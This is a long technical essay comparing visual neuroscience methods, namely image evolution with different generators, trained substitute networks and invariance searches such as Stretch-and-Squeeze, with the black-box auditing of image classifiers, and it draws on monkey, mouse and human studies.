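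In the last layer, DeePSim's less realistic images score higher than BigGAN's, even though BigGAN has a setting for each ImageNet category and can make a photorealistic picture of what a category score is supposed to detect. An auditor who compared the two generators by score alone would choose DeePSim every time and might never see a realistic example. As in the brain, the difference was smaller in the deepest layers than in earlier ones, but it was present in all of them.

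Wang and Ponce attribute it to a known bias of image classifiers towards texture. In PIT, the two generators did equally well, and they take this contrast as a sign that current networks don't capture how this part of the brain works. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, reports a related gap for moving images. Responses in macaque inferotemporal cortex depended mostly on appearance at first and later tracked motion regardless of appearance, and none of the models Kar tested reproduced this change.

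DeePSim's advantage could also have causes other than texture bias. DeePSim can produce a wider range of images, which would help it reach a high score for almost any unit. It may also suit convolutional networks unusually well, as Xiao and Kreiman suggested, perhaps because the networks' responses are nearly linear in its codes. Wang and Ponce's analysis of 21,096 units in CaffeNet is evidence against this linear explanation, because the activations of deep units were easier to predict linearly from BigGAN's codes, specifically the half that sets the category, than from DeePSim's. DeePSim's advantage therefore more likely comes from its wider range than from a simpler path to the best image.

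The contrast with PIT may also depend on how long the searches run. For artificial units in deeper layers, DeePSim needed more rounds to overtake BigGAN. DeePSim was also slower than BigGAN in PIT, where responses were noisy and the monkey would work for only a limited time. Wang and Ponce stopped sessions when the responses leveled off, but a noisy search can level off below the maximum. Repeating the searches on artificial units with realistic noise and the same number of rounds as in PIT would show how much of the contrast remains.

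### What the comparison of generators can't separate

DeePSim and BigGAN differ in whether they tend to produce textures or objects, but they also have different architectures and training goals, and their codes differ greatly in size. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which of these differences affects the neurons' responses.

If DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it should have done better in every area, and it didn't. Something about the neurons must therefore change between V1 and PIT, but the relevant change need not be from textures to objects. PIT neurons have larger receptive fields, for example, so changes to the whole picture, which BigGAN's code mostly controls, are more likely to affect them consistently. Training two generators with the same architecture and code size, one on pictures of textures and one on pictures of objects, would separate these possibilities.

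### Changing the generator in an audit

For an auditor, the fact that the generators differ matters more than the reason, because a property that appears with only one generator may come from that generator's prior. That explanation is harder to support when the property appears with both.

A second generator can add as much evidence as the first if its tendencies are independent of the first one's. Suppose a property appears in the evolved image 80% of the time if the model responds to it, and 20% of the time if it doesn't, just because the generator often draws it. Seeing the property in one image then multiplies the odds that the model responds to it by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Seeing it in an image from the second generator multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. If both generators draw the property for the same reason, the second image adds almost nothing.

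DeePSim and BigGAN are not fully independent in this sense, because both learned from ImageNet. If an auditor searched for images with a high "lawn mower" score and got grass from both generators, the grass could still come from their shared training photographs, which show mowers on lawns. A generator trained on other pictures would be a better second generator, even if its images were less realistic. A text-to-image model has different training data, but its images also reflect the associations of words.

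The auditor also needs to compare different units, as Wang and Ponce did. If grass appears as often in the images for "bucket" and "umbrella" as in those for "lawn mower", the auditor learns little about the model's concept of a lawn mower from the agreement between generators. With a hosted classifier, this comparison requires only more queries, since the other category scores are available in the same way.

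When the two generators disagree, the auditor shouldn't discard a property just because it appears in only one image. The orange-red spot would be a good candidate because it appears in both, but a watermark might appear only with DeePSim because BigGAN has no code that produces one. V1 shows the same risk, since all ten object searches failed at sites where the texture search succeeded every time. A property that only one generator can depict needs to be confirmed another way, such as by adding it to ordinary photographs and querying the model again.

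Using two generators means dividing the queries between them. If an auditor has 3,000 queries, each search gets at most 1,500, and fewer after setting some aside for confirmation. This makes little difference to a search that would level off early anyway. If neither search can get far with half the queries, it may be better to run one search to the end and use the second generator only to redraw the suspected property in a different style. If the score stays high, the property doesn't depend on how the first generator draws it.

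## Searching a trained substitute instead of the real system

Every extra search on a neuron or a hosted model, whether it uses a second generator or a new random start, takes queries from a limited supply. An experimenter can instead train a substitute network to predict the real system's responses, then search the substitute as often as they like without querying the real system again.

For a neuron, the experimenter first records responses to several thousand images and trains a network, f̂, to predict them. A computer then searches the network. It starts from a random image x and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

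x ← x + η ∇f̂(x)

Here ∇f̂(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels, and η sets the size of each step. The experimenter can compute this gradient for a network trained to imitate the neuron, but not for the neuron itself. The program usually blurs the image slightly or caps its contrast to keep the search from ending in high-frequency noise. The experimenter then shows the resulting image to the animal and measures the real neuron's response.

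### 750 neurons in mouse V1

Walker and Sinz (2019) called this procedure an "inception loop" and tried it on V1 in five awake mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times, while a microscope tracked more than 2,000 neurons through fluorescence that brightens when a cell is active. Overnight, the researchers trained a network with three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each neuron. The network also used the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that noise in the recordings allowed.

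They then chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well, and synthesized an image for each. For a given neuron, searches from different random starts ended in much the same image. Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the striped Gabor patches that textbooks associate with V1. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images, adjusted to the same brightness and contrast, along with several kinds of comparison image.

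| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Synthesized image drew a stronger response | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The researchers searched 5,000 new photographs for each neuron's best patch and matched it to the synthesized image in size, position and contrast, which made the comparison demanding. Only about a third of the neurons responded significantly more to the synthesized image than to this patch. The two often looked very similar, which is good evidence that the features in the synthesized images also occur in ordinary scenes. But the network predicted that only about two in 5,000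 photographs would produce at least three quarters of the response to the synthesized image.

Walker and Sinz also used each neuron's synthesized image as a template, predicting that the neuron would respond more strongly to pictures that matched it more closely. These predictions were worse than those made from the linear model's image, even though the synthesized image usually excited the neuron more. An auditor could similarly be misled by treating the highest-scoring input as a summary of what drives the score on ordinary inputs.

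### From a ready-made network to V4

An experimenter can start from a network that already classifies images instead of training one from scratch. In *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) kept AlexNet's weights fixed and fitted a regression from its third convolutional layer to the responses of 75 V4 sites in two monkeys. For each site, they generated five images by running 700 gradient steps from each of five random starts, then showed the images to the monkeys on a later day. At 41 of the 62 sites with reliable recordings, at least one of the five images drew a stronger response than any of 640 comparison pictures. Those pictures showed computer-rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds and had not been chosen to suit any particular site, so they were easier to beat than the patches in the mouse experiment.

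The full study followed in 2019, with three monkeys. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells* reports that responses to the synthesized images were stronger than those to any natural picture at 40 of 59 sites and typically exceeded a site's strongest natural response by 39%. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping the others quiet. At 25 of 33 sites, synthesized images did this significantly better than natural ones.

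MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the substitute's predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthesized images it had helped create. The synthesized images still worked because a substitute can correctly predict which changes raise a response without correctly predicting how much they raise it. The images it suggests may therefore be useful even when its predicted scores are inaccurate.

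#### More than 1,200 neurons

In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a much larger scale. They recorded more than 1,200 single neurons in two monkeys (the preprint gives both 1,224 and 1,244), using 9,000 to 12,000 gray photographs per session. Their substitute predicted responses using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses. They synthesized 50 images for each of the 889 neurons with a correlation above 0.3, or 44,450 images in total, at about two minutes per image. The same number of direct searches, at 20 to 40 minutes each, would have taken 15,000 to 30,000 hours of a monkey's time.

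Some of the images contained fur-like textures, grids, curves or shapes resembling eyes. A clustering algorithm sorted the images into 17 groups, many of which look like the images that excite units in artificial classifiers. Willeke and colleagues suggest that V4 and these classifiers may encode images in similar ways.

For the retest, they recorded neurons, trained a substitute and showed the new images on the same day. They chose the six best-predicted neurons in each session and made one image for each. They also used the substitute to select seven patches per neuron from 5,000 photographs as controls. After they excluded neurons that they could not track or whose responses had changed, 55 neurons from one monkey remained. On average, these neurons responded more strongly to their synthesized images than to the matched control patches (p < 10⁻⁷).

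The substitute predicted responses to the retest images as well as responses to ordinary photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 in both cases. However, a session's retest set contained only about six synthesized images among some 48, and the rest were patches of photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on synthesized images alone, even though it looks better than the drop from 90% to 54% in the earlier V4 study. The 55 neurons were also easier to predict than the larger collection. The preprint counts them separately from that collection, so the retest is better evidence for the procedure than for any of the 44,450 images.

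In the reviews that eLife published with the preprint, both reviewers asked whether the images reflect ResNet-50 as much as V4. Willeke and colleagues reply that the real neurons preferred the synthesized images to matched natural ones. This shows that the images drive the neurons, but a substitute built on a different network might produce different-looking images that drive them equally well. The resemblance between the 17 groups and the features of artificial classifiers is especially hard to interpret, because the substitute was itself built on one. One reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with other kinds of network, such as vision transformers. If the same groups appeared, they would be harder to attribute to ResNet-50.

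### Models of the human brain

Researchers rarely have electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so they mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, or electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Both are slow or noisy enough to make a trained substitute attractive.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) searched models fitted to the fMRI responses of eight people. They used gradients to adjust an image embedding, a list of numbers from a vision-language model, and a diffusion model turned the result into a picture. Targeting a region known to respond to faces produced pictures of faces, and targeting one known to respond to places produced buildings and landscapes. They then scored the pictures with a second model that had not guided the search. For most people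 and regions, this model also predicted stronger responses to the generated pictures than to the best natural ones. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of the first model, but both models were fitted to the same people's scans and could share errors.

They ran new scans for one target, the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. They started from 65 photographs that the models predicted would have almost no effect on it, and changed each one to raise the predicted response and, separately, to lower it. Six new participants saw all the images twice. The images meant to raise the response produced a stronger one than the original photographs, but those meant to lower it did not produce a significantly weaker one (p = 0.088). The generated images did no better than 65 natural photographs that the models had picked from 72,000 (p = 0.87).

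The scans also showed that, as a side effect, several mid-level visual areas, including V4, responded more to generated images than to natural ones, whether the generated images were meant to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Chen and colleagues think bright colors and textures may be responsible. The fairest test of the search therefore compares the images meant to raise the response with those meant to lower it, since both came from the same generator and photographs. That difference was large and highly significant. Chen and colleagues did no such retest for the visual regions, and they acknowledge that their search may "exploit prediction errors" on unfamiliar images.

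All the results in *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) are a model's predictions. The group used a genetic algorithm to improve text prompts for two-second videos, scoring each video with a model of fMRI responses. The videos for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained coherent movement, and those for a region linked to social perception showed people interacting. The amount of biological motion in a video had a correlation of 0.84 with MT's predicted response. Such a result describes the model and is a hypothesis about the brain. Tang and colleagues write that their videos "may reflect both neural selectivity and model bias" and call for tests in people.

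Gradients are not always the best way to search a substitute. In the same study, a gradient-based method produced videos that scored below the average natural video, while the genetic algorithm reliably found high-scoring ones.

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used both people and a substitute, a network that predicts a person's EEG from an image. The network's predictions correlated with real recordings at about 0.34, against a noise limit of roughly 0.39. The group used the network to search 600 photographs and to generate new images whose predicted EEG should match a target. Similarity to the target rose, but the network supplied every response in these searches.

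Li and colleagues then had ten people each memorize a picture and look at others, using their EEG to choose which pictures to show next. Over ten rounds, the participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorized. The check of whether the EEG scores agreed with these ratings covers six people, because Li and colleagues excluded four for poor recordings, without documenting a numerical cutoff. In a separate emotion task, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. The participants' ratings guided that search instead of their EEG, so it doesn't test whether brain signals can steer image generation.

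### Where a substitute goes wrong

A substitute's prediction is the true average response plus an error:

f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

For inputs like those in its training set, a well-fitted network has fairly small errors, and its high predictions are too low about as often as they are too high. Nothing keeps its errors small on other inputs. A search that maximizes the prediction f̂ can therefore succeed by finding an input with a high real response f, a large positive error e, or both. Picking the highest of many noisy readings also tends to select an overestimate, but repeating the measurement can reveal that. Repeating a query to the substitute returns the same wrong prediction, and running more searches makes its largest errors easier to find.

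An experimenter can reduce this risk by having the substitute choose among real photographs instead of synthesizing new ones. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used substitutes for V4 neurons to screen 500,000 photographs. Showing them all to a monkey would have taken more than 160 recording sessions. They then recorded each neuron's responses to the ten photographs with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest. In the typical neuron, the median response to the top ten was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to randomly chosen photographs, and the median response to the bottom ten was at the 5.5th.

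A perfect substitute would have done better, since the best ten of 500,000 photographs should beat nearly every one in a random sample of a few hundred. But an imperfect substitute can still be useful. If predictions and responses both follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.5 between them is enough to put the ten photographs with the highest predictions near the 98th percentile of responses. However, screening can only find photographs that are already in the collection.

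#### Small changes to faces

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, used a substitute to attempt a harder task, altering photographs of human faces slightly so that face-selective neurons in macaques would respond as they do to monkey faces. They fitted a ResNet-101 to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey to about 1,000 pictures of objects. On new pictures of the same kind, it explained around 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses. They then used its gradients to alter 20 human faces.

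To judge the results, they trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only the responses of neurons in two monkeys. It was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. At the largest change tested, it labeled 19% of the altered human faces, or about four of the 20, as monkey faces. The rate was 21% for an image-translation network that used no neural recordings and 10% for blending each face with the most similar monkey face. The substitute's changes had some effect on the neurons, but the recordings gave it no clear advantage over the best alternative. The recordings helped more when people judged the images. People labeled 64% of the substitute's images as monkeys, a higher rate than for any method without neural recordings.

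The group also made adversarial images that fooled 14 artificial networks together. These images had almost no effect on monkey neurons or people, and the networks changed their answers after alterations more than 100 times smaller than primates needed. The network behind the substitute was one of the 14, so fitting it to neurons probably accounts for much of the substitute's success. An auditor who builds several substitutes should be cautious when they agree, because related networks can share an error that the original doesn't have.

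Yuan and colleagues then measured how far such predictions extend beyond the training set. They left out whole categories of image, such as all the monkey faces, fitted the model to the rest and tested it on the missing category. Its predictions were much worse than for new images from the categories used in fitting, even when the training and test images were all unaltered pictures. This held across eight networks and four ways of fitting them. A substitute can therefore be unreliable on ordinary photographs that differ from its training images, even before a search produces anything strange.

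### Copying a hosted model

An auditor can build a substitute for a hosted classifier by submitting several thousand images, recording the scores and training a network to reproduce them. One advantage over modeling a neuron is that the scores are less noisy. Another is that the classifier is itself an artificial network, so a substitute with a similar design may learn similar features.

In a small test, Gondur and colleagues trained five-layer networks to imitate their V4 substitutes, which could supply responses to far more photographs than a monkey could view. Networks trained only on photographs that drew strong responses were worse at predicting responses to a random sample than networks trained on both the strongest and the weakest. An auditor who wants to copy a "lawn mower" score should therefore train on low-scoring images as well as lawn mowers.

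In the face experiment, the images that Yuan and colleagues made with the neuron-fitted substitute also fooled the artificial networks 80% to 100% of the time, even at the smallest change tested. Errors may therefore carry over between artificial networks much more easily than from a network to a brain. The evidence is limited because the tested networks included the one on which the substitute was based, and an auditor may not know a hosted model's design. None of these experiments tested whether a copy learns the unintended concepts of the model it imitates.

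Rare concepts are the hardest to copy. Suppose a watermark raises the "lawn mower" score, and one image in 1,000 contains it. An auditor who submits 5,000 images will record about five examples. A copy that ignores the watermark but is otherwise perfect will still match the original on 99.9% of new images from the same source, so it will do very well in any ordinary test. But because the watermark doesn't affect the copy's score, nothing will guide a search of the copy toward it, however long the search runs. If only one image in 10,000 contains the watermark, there is a 61% chance that the auditor's 5,000 images will include no examples at all.

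Retesting exposes properties that the substitute gets wrong, but it can't correct this kind of error because it can't reveal a property that the search of the substitute never found. The auditor therefore needs training images from many sources, including some with deliberately added marks, borders and text, and should keep some queries for searching the original directly.

### What to retest on the original

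The auditor has to submit the substitute's best inputs to the original model and report the scores it returns, not the predicted ones. They should decide in advance how many inputs to test, and count the failures. If 20 inputs have high predicted scores and only five score highly on the original model, those five may still be interesting, but the auditor should put little trust in the substitute's other predictions. The test should also cover some of the model's outputs that the substitute predicts poorly, because the animal experiments mostly retested neurons that their substitutes predicted well.

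Good comparison images matter as much as the retest itself. In several of the animal studies, researchers also used the substitute to choose the natural control images, so a feature it had failed to learn could be missing from both the synthesized images and the controls. An auditor can add the highest-scoring real images already measured on the original model and, as when comparing generators, images synthesized for other categories.

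When the proposal is a small change to an existing image, the auditor should also test a change of the same size that ought not to work. Yuan and colleagues did this by turning their changes upside down before adding them to the faces. For the image-translation network, the inverted changes still made the neurons' responses look like responses to monkey faces in 16% of cases, compared with 21% for the upright ones, a difference that was not significant. Without this control, they would have overestimated how much the exact design of the change mattered.

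An auditor can then add the retest results to the training set. Each failure shows where the substitute was wrong, so it is likely to be more informative than another ordinary photograph. Walker and Sinz completed their loop only once but proposed repeating it with images close to the best one. With 3,000 queries, an auditor might use 2,000 to train the first substitute, 400 on four rounds of retesting and retraining, and the last 600 on a short direct search and confirmation.

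The auditor should also test controlled edits, such as removing the grass from a photograph of a lawn mower, on the original model, because testing them on the substitute would only show what the substitute has learned.

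## Mapping what a unit ignores as well as what it prefers

A single evolved image doesn't show which of its properties raise a "lawn mower" score and which are incidental, and even removing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose the picture shows a machine with wheels on grass, and either wheels or grass is enough for a high score. The score stays high when the auditor removes only the wheels or only the grass, so they would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The auditor therefore has to make many changes to the image, sometimes several at once, and record which lower the score and which leave it unchanged.

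### The curve around a peak

In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) measured how a neuron's response changes as an image moves away from the evolved one. After each search, they took the three directions in which the search had moved farthest, laid a grid of image codes over a half-sphere in that space, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures. The responses formed smooth, bell-shaped hills around the evolved image. They conclude that visual neurons are well described as signaling how close an image is to a prototype.

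Other researchers had reported ramps for face neurons, with responses that keep rising towards one end of the range. A bell-shaped curve means that a neuron responds most to a certain amount of some property, and that going past this amount lowers the response. With a ramp, the response keeps rising as the property increases, at least over the range tested so far.

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce took straight slices through BigGAN's code space. They started from z*, the average code of the last round of a search, and moved along one direction v at a time:

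r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

Here α is the distance moved. They used up to 20 directions per session, half within the category numbers and half within the rest of the code. Along each direction they chose nine images, spaced so that the visible change was about the same for every direction, and showed each image five to seven times.

| Preceding search | Directions tested | Response changed significantly | Of these, bell-shaped | Of these, ramp-shaped |
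|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised firing strongly | 660 | 342 (52%) | 178 (52%) | 41 (12%) |
| Did not | 436 | 103 (24%) | 26 (25%) | 37 (36%) |

"Bell-shaped" means a single peak inside the sampled range. This is the most common shape after a good search, but more than a third of the responsive directions in each row fit neither description.

A search that stops before reaching the peak can make a bell-shaped response look like a ramp. Suppose the response along some direction is exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the peak. If the search stops at x = −1.5 and the experimenter samples from x = −2 to x = −1, the response climbs steadily from 0.14 to 0.61. If the search had reached the peak, an equally wide range around it would have shown 0.88 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Some reports of ramps in face neurons may therefore come from stimuli that were all on one side of a peak, although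 these experiments didn't test those neurons.

In the same example, an experimenter could easily mistake a preference for indifference, because a drop from 1 to 0.88 is hard to detect in a handful of noisy spike counts. About half the directions in the first row of the table showed no significant change, but some of those neurons may have needed larger steps or more repeats. Before calling a property irrelevant, an auditor should keep changing it until the score falls or the property can't change any further.

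### Images that produce the same response

A set of images that all produce the same response c is called a level set:

Ω_c = {G(z) : f(G(z)) = c}

On the half-sphere maps, such a set is often a closed loop around the peak, like a contour line around a hilltop. Wang and Ponce followed one of these loops for a neuron in posterior inferotemporal cortex whose evolved image was a round, red-pink object. Along the loop, the object kept roughly the same shape but changed through nearly every hue. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also excited the neuron strongly. The evolved image alone would have suggested that the neuron responds to pink things.

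However, the loop was at 80% of the maximum, so moving from the peak to any of those hues reduced the response by a fifth. Color affected this neuron less than shape did, but the evidence doesn't show that color had no effect.

Most of the loops could not be named so easily. Wang and Ponce suggest that a unit tuned to several features can respond equally when an image has less of one and more of another, and that mixture of changes may not match any word. They also point out that a loop of equal response is easy to find, since any isolated peak on a map has one around it. Finding an invariance is therefore unsurprising, and an auditor learns more from which visible properties change along it, and by how much.

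Units in later layers allow fewer such changes near the peak. In a ResNet50, Wang and Ponce compared the images farthest from and nearest to the peak that produced a given response on the same hill. In the layer before the output, the farthest was on average only 1.77 times as far away as the nearest, so the response fell at a similar rate in every direction. For units in the middle layers, the response fell steeply in some directions and stayed nearly flat in others. Wang also found that in AlexNet, the response depended on more directions in later layers than in early ones. A random change to an image will usually lower a late unit's response, so finding a large change that doesn't lower it requires a separate search.

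An evolved image also can't show what lowers the response, because the search has removed it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes V4 neurons whose least effective images share features, such as particular contours, colors or textures, that consistently suppress firing. If a property is missing from the evolved image, that property may have no effect on the unit or may lower its response. Adding the property and querying again distinguishes the two cases.

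### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, built a search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while producing nearly the same response. They call it Stretch-and-Squeeze. The reference, x*, is usually an evolved image. The search has two objectives:

stretch: maximize ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖

squeeze: minimize |f(x) − f(x*)|

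Here f is the response of the chosen unit, and h describes the image at some earlier stage, either as pixel values or as the activations of a middle or late layer. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Swapping the objectives gives an adversarial search for the smallest change to the image that changes the response most.

The two objectives conflict, since the farther an image gets from the reference, the harder it is to keep the response. Consider four candidate images:

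| Image | Distance from the reference | Response lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 3 |
| D | 280 | 6 |

B is better than C on both objectives because it is farther away and loses less response. Nothing in the table beats A, B or D on both, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises. One could instead combine the objectives into a single score, but the highest scorer would depend on an arbitrary weighting. B scores highest if each unit of lost response cancels 50 units of distance, and D scores highest if it cancels 10.

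Tausani and colleagues rank the images on the front ahead of the others, then find the next front among those that remain, and so on. Within a front, images that better preserve the response come first, so the order here is A, B, D, C. CMA-ES then moves towards the top 30% of the ranking. It searches the codes of a generator from the same family as DeePSim, with 50 images per round and up to 500 rounds.

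#### Results for 77 output units

The main test used 77 units, each a category score of a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, meaning its training included images altered to fool it. Tausani and colleagues made ten images per unit with each version of the search and measured distance in pixels. The invariant images lowered the response by 34% on average, with a standard deviation of 11% across units, and ended up at a distance of 271 from the reference. The adversarial images moved a distance of only 72 but lowered the response by 111%, which took it below zero.

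Each image has 150,528 color values between 0 and 1, so a distance of 271 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.7 per value. Two photographs of the same category differ by about 0.37. To differ by 0.7, an image must be light in most of the places where the reference is dark, and dark in most of the places where it is light. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the unit. The unit kept two thirds of its response at a difference of 0.7, but a typical change of less than 0.2 silenced it when the search chose the change for that purpose.

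Rotating, shifting or resizing the evolved image changed its pixels less, but the most extreme of these changes reduced the response more. Researchers usually test invariance with these changes, and a unit can be fairly sensitive to them while tolerating others that nobody thought to try.

An image described as "invariant" can lose a third of the unit's response. Tausani and colleagues call this loss minor, and point out that most of the images activated their unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs did. Some of the loss comes from their stopping rule. A search ended once 90% of a round's images matched the unit's response to the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, a level that evolved images often exceed by a wide margin. The result shows that a strong response doesn't require the properties that changed, but those properties may still affect its strength.

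Both objectives were necessary. With the squeeze alone, the search behaved like repeated runs of an ordinary search from random starts, and found images that activated the unit strongly but stayed much closer to the reference. With the stretch alone, the images moved away from the reference, but the unit's response stayed near its starting level.

Tausani and colleagues also ran the search on 50 units in each of two hidden layers, without knowing in advance what those units preferred. Across several invariant images for the same unit, one region kept its pattern while the surroundings changed. In the examples they show, comparing these images identifies the part that matters to the unit more clearly than the evolved image does. This is a visual judgment, and deleting the region and measuring the unit's response would test it.

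#### Pixels, middle layers and late layers

The choice of h determines which changes the search finds. For the "cup" score, as for others, pushing the image away in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast, and sometimes size. Pushing it away in a middle layer mostly changed texture and color, and pushing it away in a late layer produced different viewpoints or several objects instead of one.

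Tausani and colleagues describe these labels as approximate. To check that the three sets of images differ, they trained a classifier to distinguish them using a few dozen summary measurements of the pixels. It was right more than 80% of the time for the adversarially trained network and almost always for the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the sets differ, but not that "texture" or "viewpoint" correctly describes how.

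For the score of one category, the chickadee, 500 invariant images were collected at each stage to estimate how many independent ways the images varied. A method that allows for curved sets gave 10 to 30, while one that assumes straight directions needed 230 to 340. A short list of tolerated changes, such as "size, color and pose", would leave out most of them.

### Do people recognize the images?

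If an image keeps a high "cup" score but people don't see a cup in it, the model's concept of a cup differs from theirs. Tausani and colleagues looked for such differences using natural photographs from 12 categories as references. They searched for invariant images at each of the three stages, in a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a twentieth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of the 12 categories.

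People recognized images from the adversarially trained network far more often than those from the standard network. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the search measured distance in pixels, and it fell with each later stage. For the standard network, recognition was best when the search measured distance in the late layer, and it did not differ detectably between the other two stages.

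The researchers gave the same task to 12 other networks, six standard and six adversarially trained. Guessing would give 8%.

| Network searched | Distance measured in | Standard networks correct | Adversarially trained networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard | Middle layer | 48% | 26% |
| Standard | Late layer | 78% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
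| Adversarially trained | Middle layer | 72% | 86% |
| Adversarially trained | Late layer | 72% | 89% |

The rise for the standard network is large. The fall for the adversarially trained network is smaller, and it happens entirely between the pixels and the middle layer. Only the human data show a further decline.

Evolved images alone would have made adversarial training look better. People recognized the images evolved for the adversarially trained network about as well as photographs, which suggests that its concepts match ours. The invariant images show that it also gives high scores to pictures people find harder to identify.

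Some of the trend in the standard network could arise because some searches got further than others. In the runs on 77 units, 87% of its pixel searches hit the 500-round limit, compared with 6% of its late-layer searches. The pixel searches that hit the limit reached on average 77% of the response to the best photograph, so their images may be hard to recognize partly because they contain less of what the unit responds to. This can't be the whole explanation, because pixel searches on the adversarially trained network also hit the limit more often than late-layer searches, yet they produced that network's most recognizable images.

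The trends also depend on the type of training. The adversarial training in these tests limited the total change to an image. When Tausani and colleagues instead used a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, similarly trained networks recognized its invariant images equally well or better at later stages. For a vision transformer, which has a different design, images pushed away in pixels were the hardest to recognize, as for the standard ResNet50.

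An older test, which uses metamers, gave the opposite result for standard networks. Metamers are synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer. Tausani and colleagues made metamers for the late layer of the standard ResNet50, and other standard networks recognized only 31% of them, compared with 78% of the late-layer images from Stretch-and-Squeeze. The results are compatible because a metamer has to match the photograph in that layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes its images as far from the photograph in that layer as it can. An auditor who reports that a model's invariances "make sense to people" has to say which test produced them.

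### Twenty images for one mouse neuron

All the results from Stretch-and-Squeeze come from artificial networks. For biological neurons, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) introduced "diverse exciting inputs", a set of different-looking images that all excite the same neuron. The full study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), calls them "varied exciting inputs".

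The group trained a substitute on each mouse's responses to about 5,000 photographs, as Walker and Sinz had done. For each neuron, they then synthesized 20 images whose pixels differed as much as possible, while each image kept at least 85% of the highest predicted response. The method gave the right answers on simulated cells with known properties. The 20 images for a simple cell were nearly identical stripes, and those for a complex cell had stripes in different positions.

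When the mice saw the varied images, 500 neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image. The group also showed 318 neurons control images that were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any of the 20 varied images. Controls made by changing the best image in random directions drew only 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of photographs drew 63%. The neurons' tolerance therefore depended on the kind of change, not just its size.

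Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture, almost regardless of which piece of the texture appeared there. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. Images with the fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of texture in the other produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images. Images that treated the entire field as texture produced 31%.

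They then blanked out each part of the best image. The response fell to 74% without the fixed part and to 33% without the variable part, so it depended more on the part that varied most across the 20 images. The texture's position did not affect the response, but removing the texture or substituting another neuron's weakened it. Varying regions therefore need the same deletion test as constant ones, because an auditor who kept only what several high-scoring images shared would discard the part that contributes more to this kind of neuron's response.

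Some of these invariances could be artifacts of the substitute. But the group got similar images with a substitute that had a different architecture and with another synthesis method, and the real neurons responded roughly as predicted. For most of the tests, the group had picked neurons with unusually varied images, but a random sample of well-predicted neurons gave similar results.

An animal may still be able to tell two images apart when a single neuron responds to both in the same way. Ding and colleagues took two of the varied images for each of 149 neurons and tried to tell from the activity of the whole recorded population which one the mouse was viewing. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, a change that doesn't affect a classifier's "lawn mower" score may alter its other scores, so an auditor should record all of them.

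### Which tests work from outside

| Test | What it requires from the model |
|---|---|
| Curves around an evolved image | A numerical score |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, distance in pixels | A numerical score |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, distance in a middle or late layer | A score and activations from that layer |
| Varied exciting inputs | Enough scores to train a substitute |

Curves take few queries to measure if the classifier always returns the same score for the same image. Twenty directions with eight new images each take 160 queries, plus one for the image in the center. A full run of Stretch-and-Squeeze takes 25,000 queries for one image, so an auditor limited to a few thousand would have to stop it early or run it on a substitute model and retest the results on the original classifier.

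Access to inner activations doesn't have to be complete. Tausani and colleagues got similar images when they measured distance with only 100 of the middle layer's 200,704 units. This is encouraging for physiologists, who always record a small sample of neurons, but someone who can only query a hosted model can't read any of its inner activations.

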